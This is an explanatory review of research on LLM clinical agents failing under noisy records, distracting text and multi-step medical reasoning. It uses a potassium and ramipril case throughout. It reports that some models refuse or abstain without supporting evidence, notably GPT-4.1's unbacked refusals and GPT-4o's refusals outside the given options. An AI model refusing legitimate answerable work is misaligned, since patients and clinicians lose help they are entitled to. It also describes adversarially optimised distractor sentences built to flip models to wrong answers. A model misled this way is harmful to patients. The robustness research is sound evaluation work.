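# Where LLM Agents Fail in Clinical Settings: Noisy Information and Complex Medical Reasoning

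## What clinical agents are, and what counts as noise and complex reasoning

A clinical agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory or other models to carry out a medical task over several steps. On its own, a large language model turns input text into output text in a single pass. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, limits the number of steps and reads the model's output. The tools let the model search an electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. The model can also run calculations, look up guidelines and, in some systems, write orders into the record.

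Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it has at least one of four features: a loop in which earlier outputs shape later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, a memory that lasts across steps, or several roles that divide the work. Asking a general-purpose model a medical question does not qualify. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, defines agents mainly by planning, tool use and adjustment to intermediate results, and treats memory as optional. Ardic considers human oversight a safeguard for deployment, not part of the agent. The field is already large. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and provisionally included 557 studies.

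### One question through five architectures

An agent's architecture is the arrangement of its model, any other models, tools and memory, and the order in which they are used. To see how common architectures differ, suppose a person with heart failure and weak kidneys takes ramipril, an ACE inhibitor (a type of blood-pressure and heart drug), and asks, "Is my potassium safe, and should my dose change?"

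Noisy information and complex medical reasoning are related problems. Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm. RQIA, the health and social care regulator in Northern Ireland, warns in a guideline that hyperkalaemia is more likely when people with kidney disease take ACE inhibitors and related drugs. In a primary-care protocol, North Bristol NHS Trust gives the normal potassium range as 3.5 to 5.3 mmol/L and grades 5.5 to 5.9 as mild hyperkalaemia, 6.0 to 6.4 as moderate and 6.5 or more as severe.

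A model on its own can use only the question and what it learned in training. It doesn't have a patient's potassium value unless someone types it in. If someone enters 5.8, the model can classify it as mildly high, but the result could be a year old, and the model has no record to check it against.

A tool-using agent can look up information in a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The model works out what is missing, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it can answer. For this question, it might fetch the latest potassium result, then a measure of kidney function, then the current prescription. Each call can also bring in wrong information, and an early mistake can affect every later step. If the first call returns a potassium result of 4.6 from March when yesterday's was 5.9, the agent may see no reason to check kidney function and so skip the step that might have exposed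 the error. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes this as a frequent pattern in tool-using agents generally, with local errors cascading into later decisions.

Some designs divide the labour among a planner, which lists the steps, an executor, which runs them, and a verifier, which checks the results before the system answers. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes EHRFlow, which plans by splitting a physician's request into smaller analyses, and TrustEHRAgent, which estimates its confidence and declines to answer when that is low. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for heart signals from wearable devices in which a planner chooses among 29 tools. A validation step then checks that the plan is complete, the tools ran, the required fields are present and the tools agree with one another. If something is missing, the system plans again.

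These checks catch a failed or empty call. But they would pass a potassium of 6.1 from a damaged blood sample, because the output is complete and well formed, unless another source contradicted it. A verifier that compares results with the plan will also miss a step the plan left out from the start, such as finding out whether the person feels ill.

Agents also take input from retrieval, which brings in passages from guidelines, drug labels or papers, and from memory, which carries over facts from earlier steps or conversations. Either can be outdated or unsuited to the patient. A retrieved protocol may be an old edition, or one written for hospital wards when the patient is at home. Memory may still hold "ramipril 5 mg" from the spring although a cardiologist doubled the dose in June, so the agent reasons from half the real dose. Fan and colleagues warn that such a system can pass on outdated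 evidence as confidently as valid evidence, and that stored information can conflict with the current record or perpetuate an earlier error. An agent can therefore make a mistake and, weeks later, treat it as a fact about the patient.

In a multi-agent system, several instances of a model take on roles, such as a general practitioner, a kidney specialist and a pharmacist, and discuss a case until they produce one answer. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, found this design fully implemented in about 82% of the 49 studies they reviewed. About 98% had no means of detecting drift, the gradual change in data or behaviour that makes a system less reliable over time. Discussion helps if the pharmacist looks up information the others lack, but if all three start from the same March result of 4.6, their agreement counts one piece of evidence three times. Discussion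 can also create errors, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

### Four sources of noise

Noise, in the broad sense, is any information in the input that is irrelevant, contradictory, outdated or wrong, as well as any relevant information that is missing. Sorting noise by where it arises is useful because the remedies differ.

| Source | What might go wrong with the potassium question | What could put it right |
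|---|---|---|
| What the user says | The person quotes an old result or forgets to mention a salt substitute | Asking again, more specifically |
| What the record holds | Another hospital's test is missing, or staff copied forward an old drug list | A second source, such as the pharmacy or the patient |
| What a tool returns | The call times out, or brings back another patient's result | Calling again and checking name, date and source |
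| What a sensor measures | Blood cells burst in the sample and released potassium | A fresh sample |

On the user's side, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, found vague instructions, instructions that contradict earlier ones, irrelevant detail, drifting topics and deliberate attempts to probe the agent's limits in logs of people using general, non-medical agents. Patients also leave things out without knowing it. For example, few people would think to mention a salt substitute when asked what drugs they take, but the UK Kidney Association's *Hyperkalaemia Algorithm in Community* lists low-sodium salt substitutes for medication review, alongside potassium supplements, certain painkillers and the antibiotic trimethoprim.

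Records can be wrong even when all the software works. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points to events that were never recorded and to copied information that is outdated or inconsistent.

A sound record can still reach the agent in a bad state. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, sort such failures into six classes:

- a tool's interface has changed, so that the old form of request no longer works
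- a service is briefly unavailable
- the data are stale or incomplete
- the data belong to another patient
- sources conflict about where a value came from or whether it is final
- an attempt to write to the record ends without a clear outcome

The last class matters most for an agent that can change a prescription. When a write request times out, the error message is the same whether or not the order went through. The agent may create a duplicate order if it retries, or leave the dose unchanged if it doesn't.

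Measurement errors can enter clinical data before any software is involved. *Pseudonormokalemia case report* puts potassium at about 140 to 150 mmol/L inside cells and 3.5 to 5.0 in plasma, so even a small leak from broken blood cells (haemolysis) raises the reading. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites a study in which 32% of emergency-department samples showed some haemolysis. Central laboratories can measure haemolysis, but bedside blood-gas analysers cannot, according to *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results*. The error can also make a dangerously low potassium level look normal, which is arguably worse than a falsely high result, because a high result at least prompts someone to check again. Motion, medication, hydration, temperature, illness and poor sensor contact can also alter readings from wearable devices, according to *ComBodied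 Agents* (2026).

An agent can recover from a timeout by retrying the tool, but retrying won't correct a potassium result of 6.1 mmol/L from a haemolysed sample, because the tool will return the same value each time.

Papers in this field use "noise" to mean quite different things. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), noise is extraneous text added to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. These distractors are irrelevant or wrong but plausible, and they do not change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues alter both what users say and what tools return, but keep every task solvable. Qiao and colleagues leave the database unchanged and alter one condition in the question so that the record no longer supports any answer.

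In one of Qiao and colleagues' cases, the agent must find the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. (Insulin moves potassium into cells, so doctors use it as an emergency treatment for high potassium.) The record shows 10 units at 09:00, but the qualifying potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it, so the correct response is that the record contains no such dose. An agent robust in the first two senses reaches the right answer despite the disturbance, whereas one robust in Qiao and colleagues' sense notices that it should stop. A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good score on the other, and averaging the two scores would be meaningless.

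### Four demands of complex reasoning

Complex medical reasoning means reaching a decision through several steps that depend on one another. The potassium question would not be easy even with clean data, because answering it requires four things that a simple lookup does not.

The agent must first decide what to find out. A potassium value is hard to interpret without knowing when the blood was taken, whether the sample was damaged, whether kidney function has fallen, whether the patient feels unwell, and what medicines they are taking. Some of this information is in the record, and some only the patient knows. The agent must also judge when it has enough. Settling on a diagnosis before gathering the evidence needed to test it is called premature closure, a familiar error among doctors too.

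The agent must then combine values over time. A potassium of 5.4 that has fallen from 5.9 means something different from one that has risen from 4.8 since the dose went up. Some of Zhu and colleagues' test questions about wearable data concern only the present stretch of signal, such as the current heart rate. Others need many stretches, such as how much of the past hour the heart spent in an irregular rhythm. The insulin case also depends on time, because both facts in it are true and only their order rules out the obvious answer.

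An agent must also apply conditional rules. Under the protocol from North Bristol NHS Trust, a person with a potassium of 5.7 who is well and has no acute kidney injury needs a repeat test within 14 days. At 6.2, the same person needs one within a working day, or should go to hospital if they are unwell. At 6.5 or above, they go to hospital regardless. The question about the dose also depends on several conditions. The UK Kidney Association's algorithm includes ruling out a falsely high result and, on some branches, stopping the ACE inhibitor or related drug. A potassium-binding drug is also an option for certain people with heart failure or advanced kidney disease whose potassium stays at 6.0 or above, but only hospital specialists may start it. A model may be able to recite all these bands and still apply the wrong one because it never established which conditions hold for this person.

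Finally, the agent must be able to revise an earlier conclusion. Suppose it sees a result of 6.1 and tells the person to contact their doctor urgently about stopping ramipril, and then a fresh sample comes back at 4.9. Either result could be faulty, so the agent has to weigh them by how staff took and handled the samples, which makes noise and complex reasoning hard to separate here. If it accepts the 4.9, it should withdraw the advice, say why, and correct what it stored in memory.

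### Accuracy, abstention and repeated runs

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is a reasonable measure when every question has an answer. For requests that the evidence cannot settle, researchers also measure abstention, which means declining to answer for that reason. Counting refusals alone would reward an agent that refuses everything, so Qiao and colleagues pair each unsupported question with a supported one and credit an abstention only if the agent has retrieved evidence that shows what is missing. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, declined 80.6% of the unsupported requests, but it had retrieved that evidence in only 35.3% of those refusals, so its success rate was 28.5%.

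Language models also vary from run to run, so the same agent may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. Two measures capture this variation. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, on the grounds that the older pass@k suits a different kind of work. A programmer can generate ten versions of a program, run automatic tests and keep the one that works, but a person asking about potassium gets one answer and has no such test for it.

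To estimate the two measures, researchers run each task n times and count the c successes. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

They then average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on a task, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 21%. Every choice of four contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%.

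The single-run success rate does not determine either measure. For example, two agents can both succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, and its runs are independent. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%.

| | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Agent B: 80% of tasks always, 20% never | 80% | 80% | 80% |

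Agent A has a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴) of failing all four runs and a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding in all four. Running it five times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to about 94%. Voting would not help Agent B, so the cases it fails need to be identified and excluded. Noise that every run shares, such as a stale result in the record, tends to produce failures like Agent B's.

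Real agents fall between the two. Qiao and colleagues report a pass@4 of 82.4% and a pass^4 of 44.5% for GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model that the company has since followed with newer ones. The model therefore solved 44.5% of the questions in all four runs, about 38% in some runs but not others, and about 18% in none.

### The records behind the tests, and the kinds of study

Many of these tests draw on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from one Boston medical centre. Version 3.1, which Qiao and colleagues use, covers about 365,000 patients in 31 tables with more than 500 million records. Its curators removed identifying details, replaced patient identifiers with random ones and shifted each patient's dates. Researchers need credentials to access it and must accept conditions on use.

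Researchers build tests from the database, so its limits apply to the tests too. An agent working on old records cannot question the patient or order a new blood sample. The records also reflect the habits of a single hospital. Answers are graded against the record, so if the laboratory reported a false potassium value, an agent that repeats it will score as correct.

Researchers study the failures of clinical agents in several ways, and the more realistic methods give them less control. The most tightly controlled experiments change one detail of an exam question and check whether the answer changes. Fault-injection experiments similarly make tools and data sources fail on purpose to see the effect. In simulated consultations, such as those in AgentClinic, the agent must get its information from an artificial patient. Other researchers compare multi-agent systems with single models on hard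 questions, or read the record of an agent's steps to see how it reached its answer. MedAgentBench and similar tests set clerical and clinical tasks in a virtual EHR, while work on personal health agents follows a person's data over a longer period. Studies with real records, clinicians and patients are the closest to practice. Fan and colleagues rank evidence in a similar order, from fixed question sets up to prospective studies in working clinics, and add that even prospective studies do not by themselves establish that a system is safe or effective.

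A medical exam score doesn't show whether an agent can do this work, because the exam writer has already selected, checked and ordered the relevant facts and made sure that one of the options is right. In the potassium case, an exam question would give the value, the trend, the kidney function and the drug list in a single paragraph. The agent wouldn't have to find the result, question the sample, ask about the salt substitute, or make sure that a dose change went through exactly once. Evaluations have still relied heavily on such scores. Fan and colleagues cite a systematic review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 5% used data from real patient care. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of the studies, and 1.2% assessed whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right.

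## Experiments that alter medical questions

Experiments that change one detail of a medical question test an agent's model on its own. The model receives the whole case at once, has no tools and usually gives one answer. An agent might do better than its model does in these experiments because it can check information, or worse because it reads more text and its early mistakes can affect later steps. The results still matter for agents, since at every step the model reads the text gathered so far and chooses what to do next. For example, if a clinic note mentions that a patient on ramipril has a sister who once had a potassium of 6.8, the agent's next step depends partly on whether its model can ignore that fact.

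### Irrelevant sentences

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* introduces MedDistractQA, a test made by adding one distracting sentence to each question in MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice licensing-exam questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes each sentence so that it uses a medical term from a wrong answer option but is irrelevant to the case. In the "nonliteral" version, the term appears in a joke or with a non-medical meaning. In the "bystander" version, it describes a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt or a pet.

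One question asks which kind of virus is causing a six-year-old boy's painful urination and red urine. The right answer is a virus with double-stranded DNA (adenovirus fits the symptoms). The added sentence reports a joke that a mystery novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a hint and chose single-stranded DNA, even though it noted that the virus this suggested doesn't typically infect the urinary tract. Treating every detail as a clue is reasonable on an exam, where writers seldom include one for no reason, but it works poorly for clinic notes and transcripts of conversations, where much of the text has no bearing on the diagnosis.

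Accuracy fell by 2.2% to 17.8% with nonliteral sentences and by 1.3% to 17.9% with bystander sentences, depending on the model. The average loss was a little under 4% for proprietary models and nearly 11% for general-purpose open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less. Further training on medical text did not consistently reduce the loss, and telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

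A second experiment, closer to what agents do, added passages retrieved from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. The change in accuracy ranged from a 10.3% loss to a 1.9% gain, so good reference material can also act as a distractor.

These results date from early 2025. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on nine open-weight models, which lost between 7.2 and 13.1 percentage points. One of them, Qwen3-8B, lost 13.1 points when it answered immediately and 7.5 when it reasoned first.

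### Sentences aimed at one wrong answer

Hong and colleagues also built a harder test, MedQA-TD, in which a distractor targets a particular wrong option. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, writes eight candidate sentences for each wrong option and discards any that point to the correct one. It then answers the question with each remaining candidate in place. If p_o(c) is the log-probability it gives to option o when candidate c is present, and g is the correct option, the procedure keeps the candidate with the largest value of

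p_o(c) − p_g(c)

over all candidates and wrong options. In other words, it keeps the sentence that most strongly tilts this model towards some wrong answer.

All nine open-weight models lost 19 to 32 points on each type of distractor, including models with medical training and models that reason before answering. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on fell from 77.5% to 57.0%. Models chose the option the distractor targeted 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without the distractor. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer.

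These losses are close to the worst possible, since the procedure searches for the most damaging sentence and puts it at the end of the case. Every model scored 4 to 10 points higher when the same sentence came at the start or in the middle. The distractor also worked best on questions where the model was already close to choosing another answer. In two models that Hong and colleagues examined closely, it flipped 57% to 78% of the correct answers with the narrowest lead over the targeted option, and 10% to 25% of those with the widest.

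Nobody knows how often real notes contain sentences like these. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, warns that test data do not always match routine clinical data in structure or completeness. Hong and colleagues found that adding up to three more stray remarks raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, because the extra remarks diluted the effect of the targeted one.

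### Finding and blocking the sentence

EXCISE is also the name of a method for undoing the damage while the model is answering. It relies on attention, the operation by which a language model weights how much it draws on each earlier word as it processes a new one. Setting the weights on a sentence to zero makes the model process the rest of the text as if that sentence weren't there, but it is difficult to know which sentence to block.

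The method first looks for influence. Let m be the gap between the scores of the model's top two answers when it can see everything, and m_i the gap between the same two answers when sentence i is blocked. The influence of the sentence is

a_i = m − m_i

In one case, the correct answer is smudge cells, a type of damaged blood cell. The added sentence says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model, Llama-3.1-8B, chooses teardrop cells. Suppose teardrop cells lead by 2.0 when the added sentence is visible and trail by 1.5 when it is blocked. The sentence's influence is then 3.5, and it becomes the candidate for blocking if no other sentence scores higher.

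Influence alone is a bad guide, because in an ordinary case the most influential sentence is often the key finding. Blocking it every time cost 7.9 to 10.2 points on questions without distractors. The method therefore adds a second check, which compares the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally to represent text) for the sentence with those for the rest of the case. With c_i for that similarity, the mismatch is

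d_i = −(c_i − mean of the other sentences' similarities) / (their standard deviation)

If a sentence has a similarity of 0.1 and the others in the case average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15, its mismatch is 2. The method blocks the most influential sentence only if its mismatch exceeds a threshold. In the main experiment, the threshold was 1 for two of the three models and 0.5 for the third.

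| Model | MedQA | MedQA-TD | MedQA-TD with EXCISE | MedQA with EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 33.7% | 56.4% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 40.7% | 57.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B (medical) | 63.0% | 37.7% | 59.2% | 61.5% |

EXCISE recovers 16.7 to 22.8 points but loses 1.5 to 2.1 points on clean questions. It takes 18 to 20 times as long as a single pass through the model, but still less than a second per question. It handles the bystander sentence worst, possibly because a relative's illness resembles the rest of a medical case. In practice, a relative's illness is sometimes evidence, so an agent that learned to discard family history would sometimes discard information it needed.

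The method works only on multiple-choice questions and requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most proprietary models. It also does not address false statements, such as an altered laboratory value, which must be checked against another source.

### Why calling a sentence irrelevant doesn't remove its effect

When Llama-3.1-8B writes out its reasoning about the parrot, it labels the feathers a red herring, then uses them as a clue and answers teardrop cells. The two outputs can conflict because they needn't come from the same computation. Writing "this is a red herring" adds text but leaves the original sentence in the input, and the model still uses that sentence when it scores the answers.

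Several of Hong and colleagues' results fit this account. When adding a distractor changed a model's answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence according to the model's hidden states in 78% to 93% of cases. The hidden states therefore contained information that the sentence didn't belong. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant material changed accuracy on MedQA-TD by half a percentage point or less. Asking Qwen3-8B to identify irrelevant statements before reasoning lowered its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

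Blocking a known distractor sentence worked much better, raising average accuracy across four models from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to their score on clean questions. The researchers also tried switching off attention heads, the model components that earlier work had linked to distraction. This raised accuracy to 58.8%, but when the added sentence pointed to the right answer, it cut accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models had become biased against whatever the sentence suggested instead of ignoring it.

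A simpler remedy, which developers can use on proprietary models, is to have the model rewrite the case without the irrelevant parts and answer from the rewrite. This gained 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B, nearly as much as EXCISE, but the gain was at most 0.9 points where the rewrite kept the distractor. It also follows that when an agent dismisses a piece of information in its log, that is weak evidence that the information had no effect.

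### More options, and no right answer

All these tests keep the right answer among the answer options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it is missing. It evaluated 15 open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on questions from MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a journal series of difficult real cases that asks "What would you do next?"

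The first change was to the number of wrong options. On the JAMA cases, average accuracy fell from 71.1% with one wrong option to 52.5% with three. Much of that is arithmetic, because a guess is right half the time between two options and a quarter of the time among four. If a model knows the answer to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy with k wrong options is

q + (1 − q) / (k + 1)

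If a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses at random on the rest, an accuracy of 71.1% with one wrong option implies that it knows about 42% of the answers. It should then score 56.7% with three wrong options. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore accounts for about 14 of the 19 points lost between the two formats, and confusion among plausible options accounts for perhaps four.

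Next, Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", which became the right choice. GPT-5.2 chose it in 83.8% of JAMA cases when there was one wrong option and 50.7% when there were three. The same formula predicts a fall to about 76%, so guessing explains only a small part of the decline here, and adding plausible wrong answers also made the model much less likely to reject them all.

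Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two abilities the humility deficit. It is a model's accuracy when the right answer is present, minus its abstention rate when the right answer is missing. For the JAMA cases with three wrong options, some of the results are:

| Model | Right answer present: chose it | Right answer missing: chose "None of the Above" | Humility deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
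| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |

Every model was worse at rejecting wrong answers than at recognising the right one. This finding is better supported than the paper's conclusion that the deficit grows with model size. The deficit does grow with size within the Llama family, but the smallest Llama has almost none because it performs at chance on both tasks. The deficit barely changes with size among the Qwen 3 models, and GPT-5.2 has a smaller one than GPT-4o. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 also has the lowest abstention rate of all, but in the results table it has the highest rate on these cases.

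The wording of the abstention option had a large effect. GPT-5.2 abstained in about 50% of the JAMA cases when the option read "None of the Above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Choosing at random would give 25%. The cases and the wrong options were the same each time. So, allowing for some variation between runs, in at least a quarter of the cases GPT-5.2 rejected every wrong option when offered "None of the Above" but picked one of them when offered "I don't know".

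Offering "I don't know" alongside "None of the Above" had little effect. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, and its rate of wrong answers on the JAMA cases rose by 3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues treat such shifts as a sign of instability, but a rise of 12 wrong answers out of 400 is weak evidence of it.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

In CLEAR, asking models to reason step by step had mixed results. With three wrong options, it raised accuracy in 12 of the 17 models on MedQA, 10 on the Indian exam questions and 7 on the JAMA cases. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points on all three sets. Step-by-step reasoning improved abstention more, by an average of 8.5 points on the Indian questions, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases.

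The evidence that reasoning harms medical accuracy is mixed. In CLEAR, step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on four-option MedQA questions by 29.8 points, from 63.6%. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, it raised the same model's score from 63.4% to 70.2%. Such a large difference suggests that the prompt or the software caused at least part of the loss in CLEAR. On MedQA-TD, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of all three models in the main experiment by 7 to 11 points, but they still scored far lower than on clean questions.

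### Missing and swapped images

Many medical questions come with a scan or photograph, which experimenters can also alter. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such stress tests on six models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*.

The simplest test is to remove the images from the questions. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA, so many of the JAMA questions are probably answerable from the text. The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of these correctly without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

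When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images dropped to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The original options must have helped the model find the answer, perhaps because exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, or because the model had seen the questions in training. With the image present, the same replacement raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are obviously irrelevant.

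Shuffling the answer options is less damaging than the paper's abstract implies. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points (10 questions) without images and rose by 4.6 points with images.

In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct, leaving the text unchanged. Clinicians face a similar change in evidence when a new blood sample contradicts an earlier one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, though the researchers acknowledge that the new images may simply have been harder to read.

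### Is multiple-choice abstention artificial?

One could object that CLEAR measures exam technique. Ordinary exams reward a guess over a blank, and the models were trained on many exam questions. When a question asks what to do next and the best option is missing, the second-best may be defensible. CLEAR's direct-answer format allows only a single token (roughly a word or part of one), so the model can't qualify its answer with "probably B, but check the kidney function first". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't mirror open-ended clinical decisions.

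GPT-4o's behaviour supports the objection. In CLEAR, it chose "I don't know" less than 3% of the time when "None of the Above" was also available. On Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without images, it scored 3.4%, far below chance, because it frequently refused to answer, even though refusal was not an option it had been given. A missing image is easier to notice than a missing answer, but the contrast suggests that abstention depends heavily on the format. GPT-4.1 declined most unsupported requests when it could query a record, though often without the evidence to justify declining.

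Other evidence counts against the objection. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" in the questions without images, the models' accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. The models mostly ruled out "Unknown" and chose among the fewer remaining options, even though they lacked the image they needed. Exam habits also don't easily explain why GPT-5.2 abstained twice as often under one wording as under another, though they might explain a low overall abstention rate.

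An agent also answers something like a multiple-choice question at each step, because its harness provides a fixed list of tools. One tool might order a repeat potassium test, another might change the dose, and a third might ask a clinician for help. The third resembles "I need assistance", the wording that GPT-5.2 chose least. CLEAR's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed agent would stop, but they justify testing several descriptions of the tool that hands a case to a person.

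### Old models and newer ones

MedDistractQA, EXCISE, CLEAR and the stress tests do not include the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in any of them is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The stress tests scored models that OpenAI had already replaced by the time *Nature Medicine* published the results, when GPT-5 was ten months old and GPT-4o about two years old.

The trends suggest that newer models would lose less accuracy when questions are altered. Stronger models resisted MedDistractQA better, GPT-5.2 rejected wrong answers more often than GPT-4o, and Gu and colleagues found modest improvement from one generation to the next. Unaltered questions are now of limited use for testing such models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives MedQA scores of 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.2% for GPT-5.2 and 90.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet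 GPT-5.2 failed to reject the wrong options in half of the JAMA cases, so a MedQA score above 90% doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

Tailoring the alterations to each model is one way to keep a test from becoming outdated. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tests 16 models this way, altering only the MedQA questions that each model first answers correctly. It extends the approach to open-ended cases from HealthBench, which 262 physicians developed. Because scores on the selected questions start at 100%, they can only fall, and part of the drop comes from questions the model first answered correctly by luck. Measuring the effect of the alterations fairly requires a control in which the model answers the same questions again unaltered.

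The age of the tested models matters less for anyone who runs a small open-weight model, for instance a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers. The nine models that lost 19 to 32 points on MedQA-TD have 8 to 27 billion parameters, a size such a hospital might well choose.

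## Experiments that introduce faults into records and tools

An agent has to fetch its own evidence, unlike a model answering exam questions, and its records may lack what it needs or its tools may fail. Some researchers study this by asking questions that the record cannot answer. Others use fault injection, which means deliberately making tools or data sources fail. Both methods give more direct evidence of how noise affects agents than exam questions do, because the agent can search further, try again or stop, and the researchers know exactly what went wrong.

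### Requests the record cannot support

EHR-RobustGym, which Qiao and colleagues built from MIMIC-IV, contains 5,486 pairs of questions that differ in one condition. The record supports an answer to the "Clean" question in each pair but not to the "Noise" question. The database is unchanged, and the agent doesn't know which kind of question it has. The agent writes database queries or short Python programs, reads the results, and has up to 20 turns to submit either an answer or NULL, which means the record supports no answer.

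With D for the database and q for the question, there are three levels of noise:

- **Record-level:** something the question needs, such as a patient, a hospital stay or an event, is absent. If u is the needed item, the set of records that match it is empty: D[u] = ∅.
- **Value-level:** the record exists, but the field that should hold the answer is blank (v = NULL) or contradicts what the question assumes (v ≠ v^q, where v^q is the assumed value).
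- **Query-level:** all the records and values exist, but no combination of them meets the question's conditions. Let C_q(D) be the set of candidate combinations, and let φ_q(C) be 1 if combination C meets the conditions and 0 if it doesn't. Then C_q(D) is not empty, but φ_q(C) = 0 for every C in it.

The question about the first insulin dose after a potassium above 6.0 mmol/L is a query-level case. The record holds both the potassium result (10:00) and an insulin entry with a dose (10 units at 09:00), so the record-level and value-level checks pass. But the dose came before the result, so φ_q = 0 for this combination, and there is no later dose, so the answer is NULL. The same question would have record-level noise if staff had never given the patient insulin, or value-level noise if they had logged an insulin entry without a dose.

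On a Noise question, NULL counts as a success only if GPT-5.2, acting as judge, finds that the agent's tool output shows what is missing. The last two columns of the table use the paper's results for each type of noise to split the failures into two kinds.

| Model | Clean: success | Noise: success | Noise: answered NULL | NULL answers backed by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 62% | 94% |
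| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 64% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 60% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 37% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 81% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 29% | 91% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 46% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% | | |

Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on Clean questions but differ by 21 points on Noise questions, so a model's score on answerable questions poorly predicts how it handles unanswerable ones. Kimi K2.5 fails in the opposite way to GPT-4.1: it rarely declines to answer, but when it declines, it has nearly always found the evidence. The table is not a fair ranking because GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning effort, while Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek ran with reasoning switched off.

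Query-level noise was the hardest kind for all seven models. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.8% of value-level questions, 58.3% of record-level questions and 43.2% of query-level questions. Success also varied from run to run. Most of the models that the researchers ran four times had a pass^4 (the chance of succeeding in all four runs) below 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83.9% of questions in at least one of four runs and 58.3% in all four.

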